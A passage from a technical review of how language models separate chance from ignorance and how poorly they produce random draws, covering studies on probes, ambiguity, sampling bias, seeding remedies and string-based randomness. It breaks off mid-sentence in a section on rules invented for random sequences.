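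*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from pairs of answers to any number. Under ordinary calibration, the answer is yes for half of the questions that receive a 50% forecast. A model could achieve this on a thousand coin flips or on a thousand questions about villages whose answers it doesn't know. Under higher-order calibration, the model must also describe the mixture of questions behind the forecast, for example "half of these are certain to be yes and half are certain to be no". A researcher can check this description by collecting several independent answers to each question, and more answers reveal more of the mixture.

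Such answers are easy to collect for coins, which anyone can flip again, but impossible to collect for next year's election, which will happen only once. A forecaster can still predict how two reruns of the election would compare, but nobody can check that prediction directly.

### Looking for ignorance inside a trained model

Pair prediction requires special training, whereas other methods try to detect ignorance in existing models. These methods need a stand-in for the truth, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model as the stand-in. It counts a small model's uncertainty as ignorance where the large model is confident, and as chance where the large model is also unsure. For example, a small model may be unsure what follows "Vänern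 is the largest lake in", even though the next word is more or less fixed, but any model should be unsure what follows "Vänern is", because many continuations are natural.

They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict these labels from the small model alone. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorised it. They also compared only tokens on which the small model was about equally unsure. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's entropy. Without further training, the probe scored 0.79 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. These results leave out tokens on which the large model was only somewhat unsure. Including them lowered accuracy from about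 85% to about 75%.

The activations evidently hold information that the forecast does not. But the labels count anything that neither model has learned as chance. If neither had been trained on text about the village, its station would get the same label as a coin flip. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different stand-in, the same model with ideal instructions, which has a similar weakness. Rewording the instructions can't supply a fact missing from the weights, so the ideal version would be uncertain too. The method is for questions about a document in the prompt, where missing facts matter less.

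Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither a larger model nor any training. It works like a pair test in which the model supplies the first answer:

1. Take a prompt and a few of the tokens that the model thinks likeliest to come next.
2. For each of these tokens, write out the prompt with the token added, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the prompt again.
3. See how confident the model has become about the next token, and keep the result for the token that made it most confident.

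A model should copy a hint when it lacks the relevant fact, but not when it knows that many continuations are possible, because the wording of one document does little to predict the wording of another.

On LLaMA 7B, this method separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. The score fell to 0.61 when LLaMA 30B was the small model, and to 0.56 for LLaMA 7B without the marker between documents. On the Pythia models, the method performed close to guessing. Copying is a noisy signal of ignorance because language models also tend to copy repeated text regardless of what they know. A model that copied coin flips for that reason would look ignorant about a fair coin.

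In a separate experiment closer to real coin flips, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small transformer on made-up questions with one-bit answers. They drew the answer once for some questions and redrew it every time for others. The first bit of each question marked its type. When the trained model had not learned an answer, it gave the two options roughly equal probability for both types. When the prompt included an answer, the model adopted it for questions with fixed answers, even if it was wrong, but kept its original probabilities for the others. A transformer can therefore learn to treat chance and ignorance differently, at least when the training data clearly label them.

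Iterated prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, also feeds answers back to the model. It adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt and measures how much the next answer depends on them. If the model has already learned the right probabilities, its earlier answers should not affect the next one. Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading text in a prompt.

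### Unclear questions and questions with several answers

Many researchers use "aleatoric" for any uncertainty that does not come from the model's ignorance. This groups chance events, such as coin flips, with ambiguous questions and questions that have many right answers, neither of which involves chance in the same way. "When did the series The Office end?" is ambiguous because there is a British version and an American one, and the user could say which. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" is clear but has many right answers.

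Hou and colleagues designed a well-known method for unclear questions. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question and a model answers each of them. The method then calculates

uncertainty due to wording = entropy of all the answers together − average entropy of the answers to each version

If the two versions of The Office are equally likely readings and the model knows both dates, the entropy is 1 bit before clarification and 0 after it, so the wording accounts for the whole bit. This is the mutual information formula with readings in place of hypotheses. But Hou and colleagues call the drop in entropy aleatoric and the entropy that remains epistemic, the reverse of the usual labels. Clarifying "Will this fair coin land heads?" leaves the entropy at 1 bit, so the method would count the coin's randomness as ignorance.

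In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) also criticise the labels because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet Hou and colleagues suggest reducing it by asking the user what the question meant.

The answers can also make an ambiguous question look clear. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) show in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a model which knows the answer under only one reading may give that answer for all of them. A clear question can also look ambiguous, if the model answers two paraphrases of the same reading differently. Nahum and colleagues therefore ignore the answers, group the clarified questions by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. On three sets of questions, this detected ambiguity with an average AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for methods that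 use answers, and took between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output tokens. Both scores are low. Even a perfect version of the method would give the coin question an entropy of zero, because the question has only one meaning.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares these sources of uncertainty on matched questions. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three questions, in which one question has a single right answer, one has several and one is too vague to answer. They then tested how well each of 16 measures of uncertainty picked out bad responses from five models. For the vague questions, any response other than a request for clarification counted as bad.

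On average, every measure did best when each question had one right answer. Several right answers made models look less sure than they should. If a model spreads its probability evenly over eight good answers, a measure based on probability gives 3 bits of uncertainty. Vague questions made models look too sure. The models almost never asked what the user meant, and instead picked one reading and answered it confidently. *MAQA* (2024) had already found that several right answers hurt uncertainty measures more than ambiguous questions did.

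The same problem appears in newer models. *Why Don't You Know?* scores the measures from 0 (discarding responses at random) to 1 (discarding the bad ones first). GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.86 on questions with one right answer and 0.30 on questions with several. The scores were 0.63 and 0.48 for GPT-5.4, and 0.48 and 0.21 for GPT-5.6. Agreement between repeated answers was also a worse guide in both newer models than in GPT-4.1.

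*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a signal for whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested. The method needs training examples already labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) argues for measuring ambiguity separately in medical questions, where ordinary uncertainty measures also do badly on vague queries.

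### Tests with known answer distributions

Tomov and colleagues wanted to know whether existing methods can measure ignorance when a question has no single answer. They defined ignorance as the divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's, which also appears in the formula for log loss. To get the true distributions, they counted how often Wikipedia links each answer to the question. When the question asked for one component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%.

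The tests covered base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The scores below show how well each method ranked questions by the model's ignorance. They work like AUROC, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy is the entropy of several sampled answers after grouping them by meaning.

| Method | Trivia with one right answer | Questions with several right answers |
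|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Iterated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Probes on activations | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 |

On a second set of ambiguous questions, most scores were between 0.56 and 0.67. When the true distribution was very spread out, many methods ranked questions in the wrong order, giving higher scores to those where the model was less ignorant.

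Tomov and colleagues explain the good scores on trivia. If only one answer is right, a model that spreads its probability over several answers must be giving too little to the right one, so high entropy implies ignorance. Low entropy usually implies knowledge, as long as the model rarely assigns high probability to a wrong answer. Neither inference holds when the true distribution is spread over several answers. Disagreement between models then also fails to measure ignorance. If one model gives heads 100% and another gives tails 100%, their average forecast is exactly right for a fair coin, yet the formula gives a full bit of ignorance. The formula gives zero bits if every model assigns the village a probability of 50%.

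The size of the drop is less certain than the reason for it. Wikipedia counts measure how often people write about something, not its probability. A model that always names heat as part of the fire triangle is correct, but the test marks it as ignorant because it never names oxygen. Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions in other text collections, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited data would match the counts. Their probes also had to predict the amount of ignorance, which is harder than sorting tokens into two well-separated groups, as the probes of Ahdritz and colleagues did.

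None of these question sets includes dice, lotteries or future events. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin to explain aleatoric uncertainty, but the tests mostly use facts that someone could look up. The made-up questions with one-bit answers are an exception, but they used a small model built for the purpose. Of the in-context coin experiments, Li and colleagues' comes closest to a pair test because it measured how far new flips moved a model's forecast, but it did not compare coins with unknown facts.

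It would be easy to test directly whether a model can tell chance from ignorance. A researcher could ask it about a fair coin, a bent coin and an obscure fact, using cases where it starts at 50% for each. The researcher would then reveal one flip or one reliable report and ask how likely a second is to match it. The right forecasts are 50% for the fair coin, 67% for the bent coin if every bias was equally likely, and nearly 100% for the fact. Because the starting forecasts are equal, any difference afterwards would have to come from how the model treats the source of its uncertainty.

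### Does the distinction depend on the observer?

Some researchers doubt that uncertainty divides neatly into chance and ignorance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a coin toss is no longer pure chance for someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. They conclude that the distinction is clear only within a particular model of the situation.

Chance and ignorance are also hard to measure separately. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure uncertainty in language-model agents, describes experiments in which estimates of chance were about as good as estimates of ignorance at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though estimates of ignorance should be better at this. The two were also equally good at predicting disagreement between human annotators. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two-way division is too crude for language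 models and proposes four sources of uncertainty instead: the input, the model's weights, its probabilities for each token, and the process that picks tokens from those probabilities. The token-picking process matters for any method that compares repeated answers, because a model at temperature 0 gives the same answer every time, regardless of what it knows.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reply to the objection about coins by redefining epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that some available experiment could reduce. They measure the reduction by the expected information gain, which is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the experiment. Whether a coin flip counts as chance then depends on what the analyst can do. Ten more flips of a coin known to be fair have an expected gain of zero. For a bent coin whose bias could be anything, ten more flips remove on average 0.22 of the 0.28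 bits of ignorance about the next flip. A high-speed camera pointed at the toss could remove up to a full bit for either coin, but few people who ask a chatbot about coin flips have one available.

Irreducible randomness is relative to an observer in the same way, but a data analyst can also use the expected gain to decide what to do next. Collecting more rows, adding a missing column or asking the user a question is worthwhile only if it would remove enough uncertainty. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) similarly treats epistemic uncertainty as missing data. A teacher who had seen a student's answers to a very large set of questions could predict the next answer except for random slips, so most of the teacher's doubt today comes from not having seen those answers.

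For some decisions the distinction makes no difference. *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, explains that someone who will base a decision only on a calibrated forecast can do no better than treat it as the true probability. A person who has to bet at once should accept the same odds on the coin and on the village. The distinction matters when the person could look at a map before betting.

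The expected gain from more data still depends on the probabilities the forecaster starts with. A model that assigns probability 1 to a coin being fair will calculate no gain from more flips, even if the coin is bent, so it will not request the data that would reveal its error. A model that gives some probability to every possible pattern will always calculate a small gain from more data, even when the data are pure noise, so it needs to weigh that gain against the effort of collecting more data.

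## Producing random draws

A user who asks a chatbot for a random digit from 0 to 9 wants each digit to have a 10% chance. Models usually state that probability correctly, but they give some digits far more often than others. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that a model told a coin lands heads 70% of the time will likewise repeat the figure when asked, but the flips it writes don't come up heads at that rate.

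### Where the draw takes place

The randomness in a language model's reply comes from the software that picks each token, so a fair draw requires the right probabilities at the right token. If the answer is a single digit, the model must give each of the ten digits a probability of 10% at the position where the answer appears. For longer answers, the probabilities must be right at several tokens. Suppose an agent in a game should choose equally among "move left", "move right" and "wait". The first word must be "move" two thirds of the time, and "left" must follow "move" half the time. A number such as 0.7421 needs the right probabilities at every digit.

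Training on text with log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write after "pick a random number", not for matching these probabilities. People pick some numbers more often than others, and a model that predicted such text perfectly would favour the same numbers.

When a model reasons before answering, the draw can happen at an earlier token. If the model writes "let's say 7" while thinking, it will probably answer 7, whatever the probabilities would have been without the reasoning. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, includes examples of such reasoning. In one, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking described an internal random number generator that had produced a 3. The model has no such generator, and it answered 8.

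### A thousand separate requests

In their main experiment, Gu and colleagues asked for one draw per conversation and repeated the request 1,024 times. They requested a digit from 0 to 9, a number between 0 and 1, and a number from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1). They compared the draws with each target distribution using a goodness-of-fit test, which gives a p-value, the probability that genuine draws would differ from the target at least as much as the model's did.

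Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro failed on all three targets. The largest of the twelve p-values was about 10⁻⁴². A coin would have to land heads about 71% of the time in 1,024 flips to give a p-value that small. The models often favoured 7, 42 and values near the middle of the range.

The order of the options also affected the draws. When the prompt listed "left, right, up, down, fire", the draws favoured "up". When it listed "up, down, left, right, fire", they favoured "left" and "right". The favourites were third or fourth in both lists, so the bias came partly from position, not only from the popularity of certain words.

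Changing the temperature did not fix the draws. Gu and colleagues tried settings from 0 to 2 on Qwen3 models, and the best p-value for the bell curve was only 7 × 10⁻⁸. When they tried settings up to 10, the draws still failed the test, and the models increasingly broke the answer format or gave absurdly large numbers.

This is because, at temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature above 0, so a model with the right probabilities for a uniform draw would not need a special setting. If one digit is 3,500 times as likely as another, it is still about 59 times as likely at temperature 2, and more than twice as likely at temperature 10. At that temperature, the software is also far more likely to pick tokens that don't belong in the answer.

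Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, and the bias remained, so reasoning was not the main cause either. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time they asked for a number from 1 to 100.

A biased draw can do practical harm when an opponent is watching. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who learns the pattern will attack the server that the model inspects least. Even perfect randomness lets 75% of attacks through, since the guard checks only one server in four. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those two models almost never inspected one of the servers.

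### Before and after post-training

Gu and colleagues also read the probabilities directly. They turned reasoning off, asked two post-trained models and the base models they were made from for a random digit, and recorded the probability of each digit at the first token of the answer. The entropy column is calculated from the reported probabilities, and a perfectly even spread would give 3.32 bits.

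| Model | Likeliest digit | Least likely digit | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 5.0% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66% | below 0.01% | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 13.6% | 5.7% | 3.27 |
| OLMo 3 7B, post-trained | 69% | 0.02% | 1.5 |

The base models spread their probability almost evenly across the digits, while the post-trained Qwen put 97% of its probability on two. The architecture can therefore produce nearly even draws. Post-training, which often rewards a single good answer, seems to have removed most of that spread.

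This comparison covers two pairs of models on one task, and base models are not reliable samplers in general. Those that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. But other post-trained models show the same kind of skew on numbers and names. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* cites a finding that Llama 2 13B Chat put more than 60% of its probability on 5 when asked for a number from 1 to 10. Mistral 7B Instruct chose the name Avery 40 times as often as its frequency in the United States would suggest.

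### Many draws in one reply

A model can correct itself if it sees its earlier draws. After writing "heads" four times, it can write "tails" to restore the balance. The sequence may have the right proportions, but each draw depends on the ones before it.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, compared random draws made in a single reply with draws made in separate conversations. They tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, from a coin with a 70% chance of a 1 to bell curves and less common shapes. Every model produced 1,000 draws each way.

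When models produced all their draws in a single reply, the typical model passed a statistical test on one of 15 distributions, and GPT-4o did best, passing on six. When each draw came from a separate conversation, ten of the models passed on none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only on the coin flip. Eight models had errors between 0.27 and 0.32 on the coin flip, close to the error of about 0.3 that a model would have if it answered 1 every time.

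A pass rate of zero can exaggerate the problem, because a test on 1,000 draws can detect small errors. If a coin landed heads 54% of the time, the test would reject it as unfair in about half of all trials. But most errors in separate conversations were much larger than that. For numbers between 0 and 1, the average distance from the target was about 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for the better single-reply results.

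The single-reply results are also less impressive than they look. GPT-4o's error for the 70% coin was 0.00004, whereas 1,000 genuine flips would typically miss the target share by about 0.01. Tests of this kind don't detect draws that match the target too closely, and they ignore order. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for 1,024 digits at once, often settled into repeating the same ten digits. Every digit then appears equally often, but anyone who spots the cycle can predict the next one. The first digit of each reply was also biased, so restarting the list does not help.

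Zhao and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 listed draws in a single reply, the fit to the target improved at first, then worsened as the list grew past about 1,000 draws. Genuine random draws would have kept getting closer to the target.

Gu and colleagues also tried a method between the two, asking for one draw per conversation but listing all the earlier draws in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the uniform distribution of digits fairly well but not the bell curve, and Qwen3-32B did poorly even on digits. Gemini's draws were also less likely to repeat recent values, an effect measurable up to ten draws back. When the prompt showed only the last draw, Gemini mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2.

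The summaries of Gemini's thinking described the earlier draws as irrelevant. One called the last value a "classic red herring" and explained that each draw is independent, but Gemini's draws still showed the pattern of avoidance.

People who commit the gambler's fallacy avoid repeats in the same way. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) compared models with people in *How Random Is Random?* and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every human bias tested, often more strongly than people did, while GPT-3.5 behaved more randomly.

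### Tests on newer models

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark of 448 problems. Some name a distribution, and others describe a situation or a short program whose output is random. One problem gives the failure rates of six components and asks for a possible number of failures. Each model answers every problem 100 times in separate conversations.

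The score depends on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap. This is the largest difference, at any value, between the share of a model's draws at or below that value and the share expected under the target distribution. A model fails a problem if genuine draws from that distribution would produce a larger gap less than once in 10,000 tries. With 100 draws, failing takes a gap of about 22 percentage points, so a model can make quite large errors and still pass. An ordinary random number generator passes every problem.

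Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, passed 33%, the best result. GPT-4o passed 24%, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. Qwen3.5-2B, far smaller than any of these, passed 18%. Newer and more capable models were therefore not better at producing random draws.

Some failures may come from misunderstanding the problem, because the models had to answer without reasoning and some of the distributions are hard to work out. The shuffling problems avoid this difficulty. In these, a model has to put a list of up to five items in random order, and its score depends on which item comes first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all of them, while Qwen3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B passed 37%.

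Letting four models reason raised their scores on the text and code problems by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B gained nothing because it kept giving the same final answer. The numbers it considered while reasoning were much more varied. They passed 47% of problems when judged on 20 draws instead of 100, compared with 17% for its final answers judged the same way. Temperature had a larger effect here than in the DeepMind experiments. Nemotron passed 40% of the text and code problems at a temperature of 1.2 and 5% at 0.1.

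Abaskohi and colleagues also compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They write that tuning slightly improved performance, but in their results the base version of Qwen3.5-2B scored 16.6% and the tuned version 13.3%, and the base version of Llama 3.2 1B led by a wider margin. This agrees with the digit experiment, though the differences are much smaller.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models without reasoning to choose at random between equivalent options, such as symbols or directions. They divided the entropy of each model's choices by the maximum possible, so a score of 1 means perfectly even choices and 0 means the same choice every time. On English text, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.78, GPT-5.1 scored 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11.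 Kimi's score fell to 0.18 when the questions were in Chinese, so a good score in one language does not show that a model can draw evenly in general.

The newest models in these tests are from the generation of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests did not include Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, which gave good forecasts in Li and colleagues' coin experiment.

### Supplying randomness from outside

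The simplest remedy is to let the model run code that calls a random number generator. When Gu and colleagues allowed this, Gemini models wrote suitable code, but the draws were still heavily biased. This was probably because the system that ran the code started each conversation with the same seed, so the first number was always the same.

Telling the models to set the seed from the current time solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line of code that does this. Even with that line, conversations that start at almost the same moment can get the same or related seeds. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a generator that keeps its state between calls, so that the model doesn't have to choose a seed in each conversation.

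A second option is to put a random number in the prompt and ask the model to convert it into a choice. To choose among seven colours, the model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and see where the number falls. The number 0.639 gives the fifth colour, since 7 × 0.639 is about 4.5. The supplied number determines the answer, so no further randomness is necessary.

Models did well when they were given a random number to work from. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the goodness-of-fit test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the bell curve, which requires harder arithmetic. Larger models also handled unequal probabilities and a mixture of two bell curves. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B passed here after failing every direct test, so their trouble was in producing randomness rather than in understanding the distribution.

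Models can work through the formula of a simple random number generator without running code. Given the program and a seed, Qwen3-8B calculated the right digit 97.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%. Both figures depend on a fresh seed for every request. When Gu and colleagues asked the models to invent the seeds, the models favoured certain seeds, and their draws became biased again. The models often failed to generate bell-curve numbers this way, because the calculation involves multiplying very large numbers.

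Verbalised rejection sampling, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses randomness from outside. Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and software supplies flips of a fair coin. The model should accept every head but only three sevenths of the tails, and ask for another flip whenever it rejects one. If it accepts a share a of the tails, then

probability of heads = 1 / (1 + a)

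which is 70% when a is 3/7. A model that wrongly accepts 60% of tails still produces 62.5% heads, so the error shrinks by more than half. In the worst cases, when it accepts all tails or none, it gives 50% or 100% heads. Xiao and colleagues found that the method substantially reduced bias in several models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3. But they designed it for coins, and the accept-or-reject step still requires the model to make a random choice. Converting a supplied number avoids that choice.

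### Extracting randomness from the model's own text

A model without an outside source of randomness can still collect it over many tokens. *String Seed of Thought*, a 2026 prompting method from Sakana AI, has the model write a random string, then calculate its answer from it. To flip a coin, for example, the model might add up the character codes and answer heads if the total is odd.

This works because small amounts of randomness accumulate. If each character's code is odd with probability p, independently of the others, the total of k codes is odd with probability

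½ − ½(1 − 2p)ᵏ

The characters must vary independently but need not be evenly distributed. Even if 90% of them had odd codes, the sum of 16 codes would be odd 48.6% of the time.

Sakana AI reports that the method greatly reduces bias in many models, and that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 come close to the accuracy of real random draws. The method also produced more varied answers on a benchmark of open-ended requests without lowering their quality.

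However, the strings can be less random than they look. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-27B began many of its strings with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2". Fixed characters add no randomness, so if eight of the 16 characters in the example above were fixed, the error in the coin would rise from 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters in a sample of 16,000.

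Guo and colleagues propose comparing two strings instead of relying on one. Their method has four main steps:

1. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
2. It compares them position by position, and writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the ones and zeros as a binary number and divides by 2¹⁶, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
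4. It converts that number to the target distribution.

Comparing strings of only four characters, K7mP and x2Qa, gives 0110. This is binary for 6, and 6/16 is 0.375. To simulate a fair coin, the model could answer heads for anything below 0.5.

The comparison cancels out preferences that both strings share. If the model favours the letter K, K is just as likely to appear in either string, so neither has an advantage. Only ties bias the result, because they count as 0. The probability of a 1 is therefore (1 − probability of a tie)/2, or 45% if a tenth of the positions tie.

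Guo and colleagues tested both methods and direct requests on five models and five distributions, taking 200 draws at a time. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap for numbers between 0 and 1. With genuine draws, the gap would stay below about 0.10 in 95% of tests.

| Model | Direct request | String Seed of Thought | Dual-seed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
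| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Claude scored 0.72 on direct requests, the same score a model would get by answering 0.72 every time. Dual-seed comparison had the smallest gap in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution, but its average gap was small enough to be typical of genuine draws in only 12 of them.

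The comparison is somewhat unfair to String Seed of Thought, which Sakana AI designed for choices among a few options. Four of the five distributions also require a difficult conversion at the end. In a test closer to the method's purpose, Qwen3.5-9B was asked to write multiple-choice questions with the right answer evenly spread over A, B, C and D. When asked directly, it put 64% of the answers at C and 3% at A. With String Seed of Thought the shares ranged from 15% to 38%, and with a shortened version of dual-seed comparison they ranged from 24% to 26%. In another task, the model had to describe people, with equal numbers of men and women. String Seed of Thought increased the share of women from 78% to 84%, while dual-seed comparison reduced it to 48%.

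In dual-seed comparison, the model writes the second string after the first, so the two may not be independent. Shuffling reduced the error, but using strings from an ordinary program reduced it further. The method also needs many extra tokens and reliable arithmetic for each draw. Guo and colleagues warn against using it for passwords or anything else an attacker might want to predict. If the model can run code, a properly seeded generator is more accurate and takes less computation.

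### Deciding to randomise

Always answering 7 when asked for a random number doesn't show that a model fails to understand randomness. When a chatbot is asked to flip a coin, its token probabilities describe how likely it is to say "heads", which is different from its forecast of how a coin will land. Similarly, someone who always calls heads at the start of a football match may know that the coin is fair.

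The two probabilities coincide only when the model is continuing a record of real flips, as in the experiments on inferring a coin's bias. There, a 90% probability of heads after a series of fair flips is both a bad forecast and a bad draw. Most studies of random generation instead asked the model for a draw, so they don't measure how well it forecasts. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B could not draw from the uniform distribution without help, although the same model described that distribution correctly and converted a supplied number correctly.

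Producing random draws well also doesn't show that a model can recognise randomness. The base version of OLMo 3 spreads its probability almost evenly over the ten digits, but it might still output a rule to explain a series of random digits.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Two models played a game with seven horses each, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both secretly chose a horse they had not yet used, and the faster horse won a point. No strategy can beat, on average, a player who picks at random from its remaining horses, so random play by both sides is an equilibrium. Before each choice, the software showed each model one of its own horses, chosen at random. To randomise, a model only had to accept the suggestion.

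Yang tested five models from 2025 with three sets of instructions. The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, played predictably under all three. The stronger ones, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly followed the random suggestions when the instructions stated that random play was the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong. Against weaker opponents, they ignored the suggestions and exploited their opponents' habits, which was good play because random choices would have given up an easy advantage.

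The study is small, with ten games for each pair of models, and it tests strategy more than the recognition of noise. A model might identify its opponent's choices as random and still follow its own plan, because every plan does equally well against such an opponent. Even so, the results show that some models will use an external source of randomness, provided they have been told that random play is the right strategy. They were less reliable at working this out for themselves. When the instructions described the game as an old Chinese tale about clever horse racing, o4-mini's first guess was that random play was the equilibrium, but it then suggested that the best strategy might be more complicated.

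## Asked for a pattern where there is none

A user might paste a series of numbers into a chatbot and ask for the rule behind it. If a random number generator produced the series, a good answer is that no rule is apparent. To count how often models invent a rule instead, researchers need a standard for how strongly a series suggests that it is random.

### Weighing chance against a rule

Which of these sequences looks more random, HHTHTHTT or HHHHHHHH? Most people pick the first, and psychology teachers like to tell them that they are wrong, because a fair coin produces each one with probability 1/256. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, side with the students. They argue that people are judging which kind of process probably produced the sequence, and Bayes' rule gives different answers for the two:

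odds of chance after seeing the data = (probability of the data under chance ÷ probability under a regular process) × odds of chance before

or, with C for chance, R for a regular process and x for the data, P(C | x) / P(R | x) = (P(x | C) / P(x | R)) × (P(C) / P(R)).

Griffiths and Tenenbaum define the randomness of a sequence as the logarithm of the first ratio on the right. It measures the evidence in the sequence itself, while the prior odds reflect what the observer already knows about the source.

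Suppose eight tosses come either from a fair coin or from a regular process that produces all heads, all tails or one of the two alternating sequences, each a quarter of the time. Eight heads have a probability of 1/4 under the regular process and 1/256 under the fair coin, so they multiply the odds of a regular process by 64. Someone who watched a stranger toss an ordinary coin might start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of chance, and after eight heads should still favour chance by about 16 to 1. But someone who found the same sequence in a computer file, and started at even odds, should now favour a regular process by 64 to 1.

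The hard part is deciding what a regular process could produce. One option gives each sequence a probability of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. The evidence for a rule, in bits, is then the number of bits that the shortest program saves over listing the sequence. But nobody can compute K in general, and this approach treats the output of a simple pseudorandom generator as highly regular, although no person would notice the pattern. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore use much simpler machines. The simplest one produces runs and alternations. With suitable settings, it reproduces an older score for how random a sequence looks, which gives one point for each run and two for each alternating stretch. Eight heads in a row score 1. The stranger's flips, TTTHHHTHHH, consist of four runs and score 4. HHTHTHTT also scores 4, for two runs and one alternating stretch.

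To test the account, 40 students at MIT judged whether sequences of eight flips came from a fair coin or some other process. When the students saw all eight flips at once, a machine that could also detect symmetry and repeated halves predicted their judgements well, with a correlation of 0.83. When the flips appeared one at a time, adding symmetry detection no longer improved the predictions significantly. So the patterns an observer can find depend partly on its memory, as they depend on computing time in the theory of Finzi and colleagues.

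### Every five numbers have a rule

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, asked language models to explain series such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. A program had picked these numbers at random from 1 to 99, so the same calculation gives this exact series a probability of about 1 in 9.5 billion.

By contrast, the sequence 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 is strong evidence of a rule. The study's arithmetic series start at a number from 1 to 9 and rise by a step from 1 to 9, so there are only 81 of them. A process that picks one of these has a 1 in 81 probability of producing this sequence, about 117 million times the probability under chance. Even an observer who initially favoured chance by 1,000 to 1 should accept the rule.

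A rule also exists for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. If n is the position in the series and k = n − 1, then

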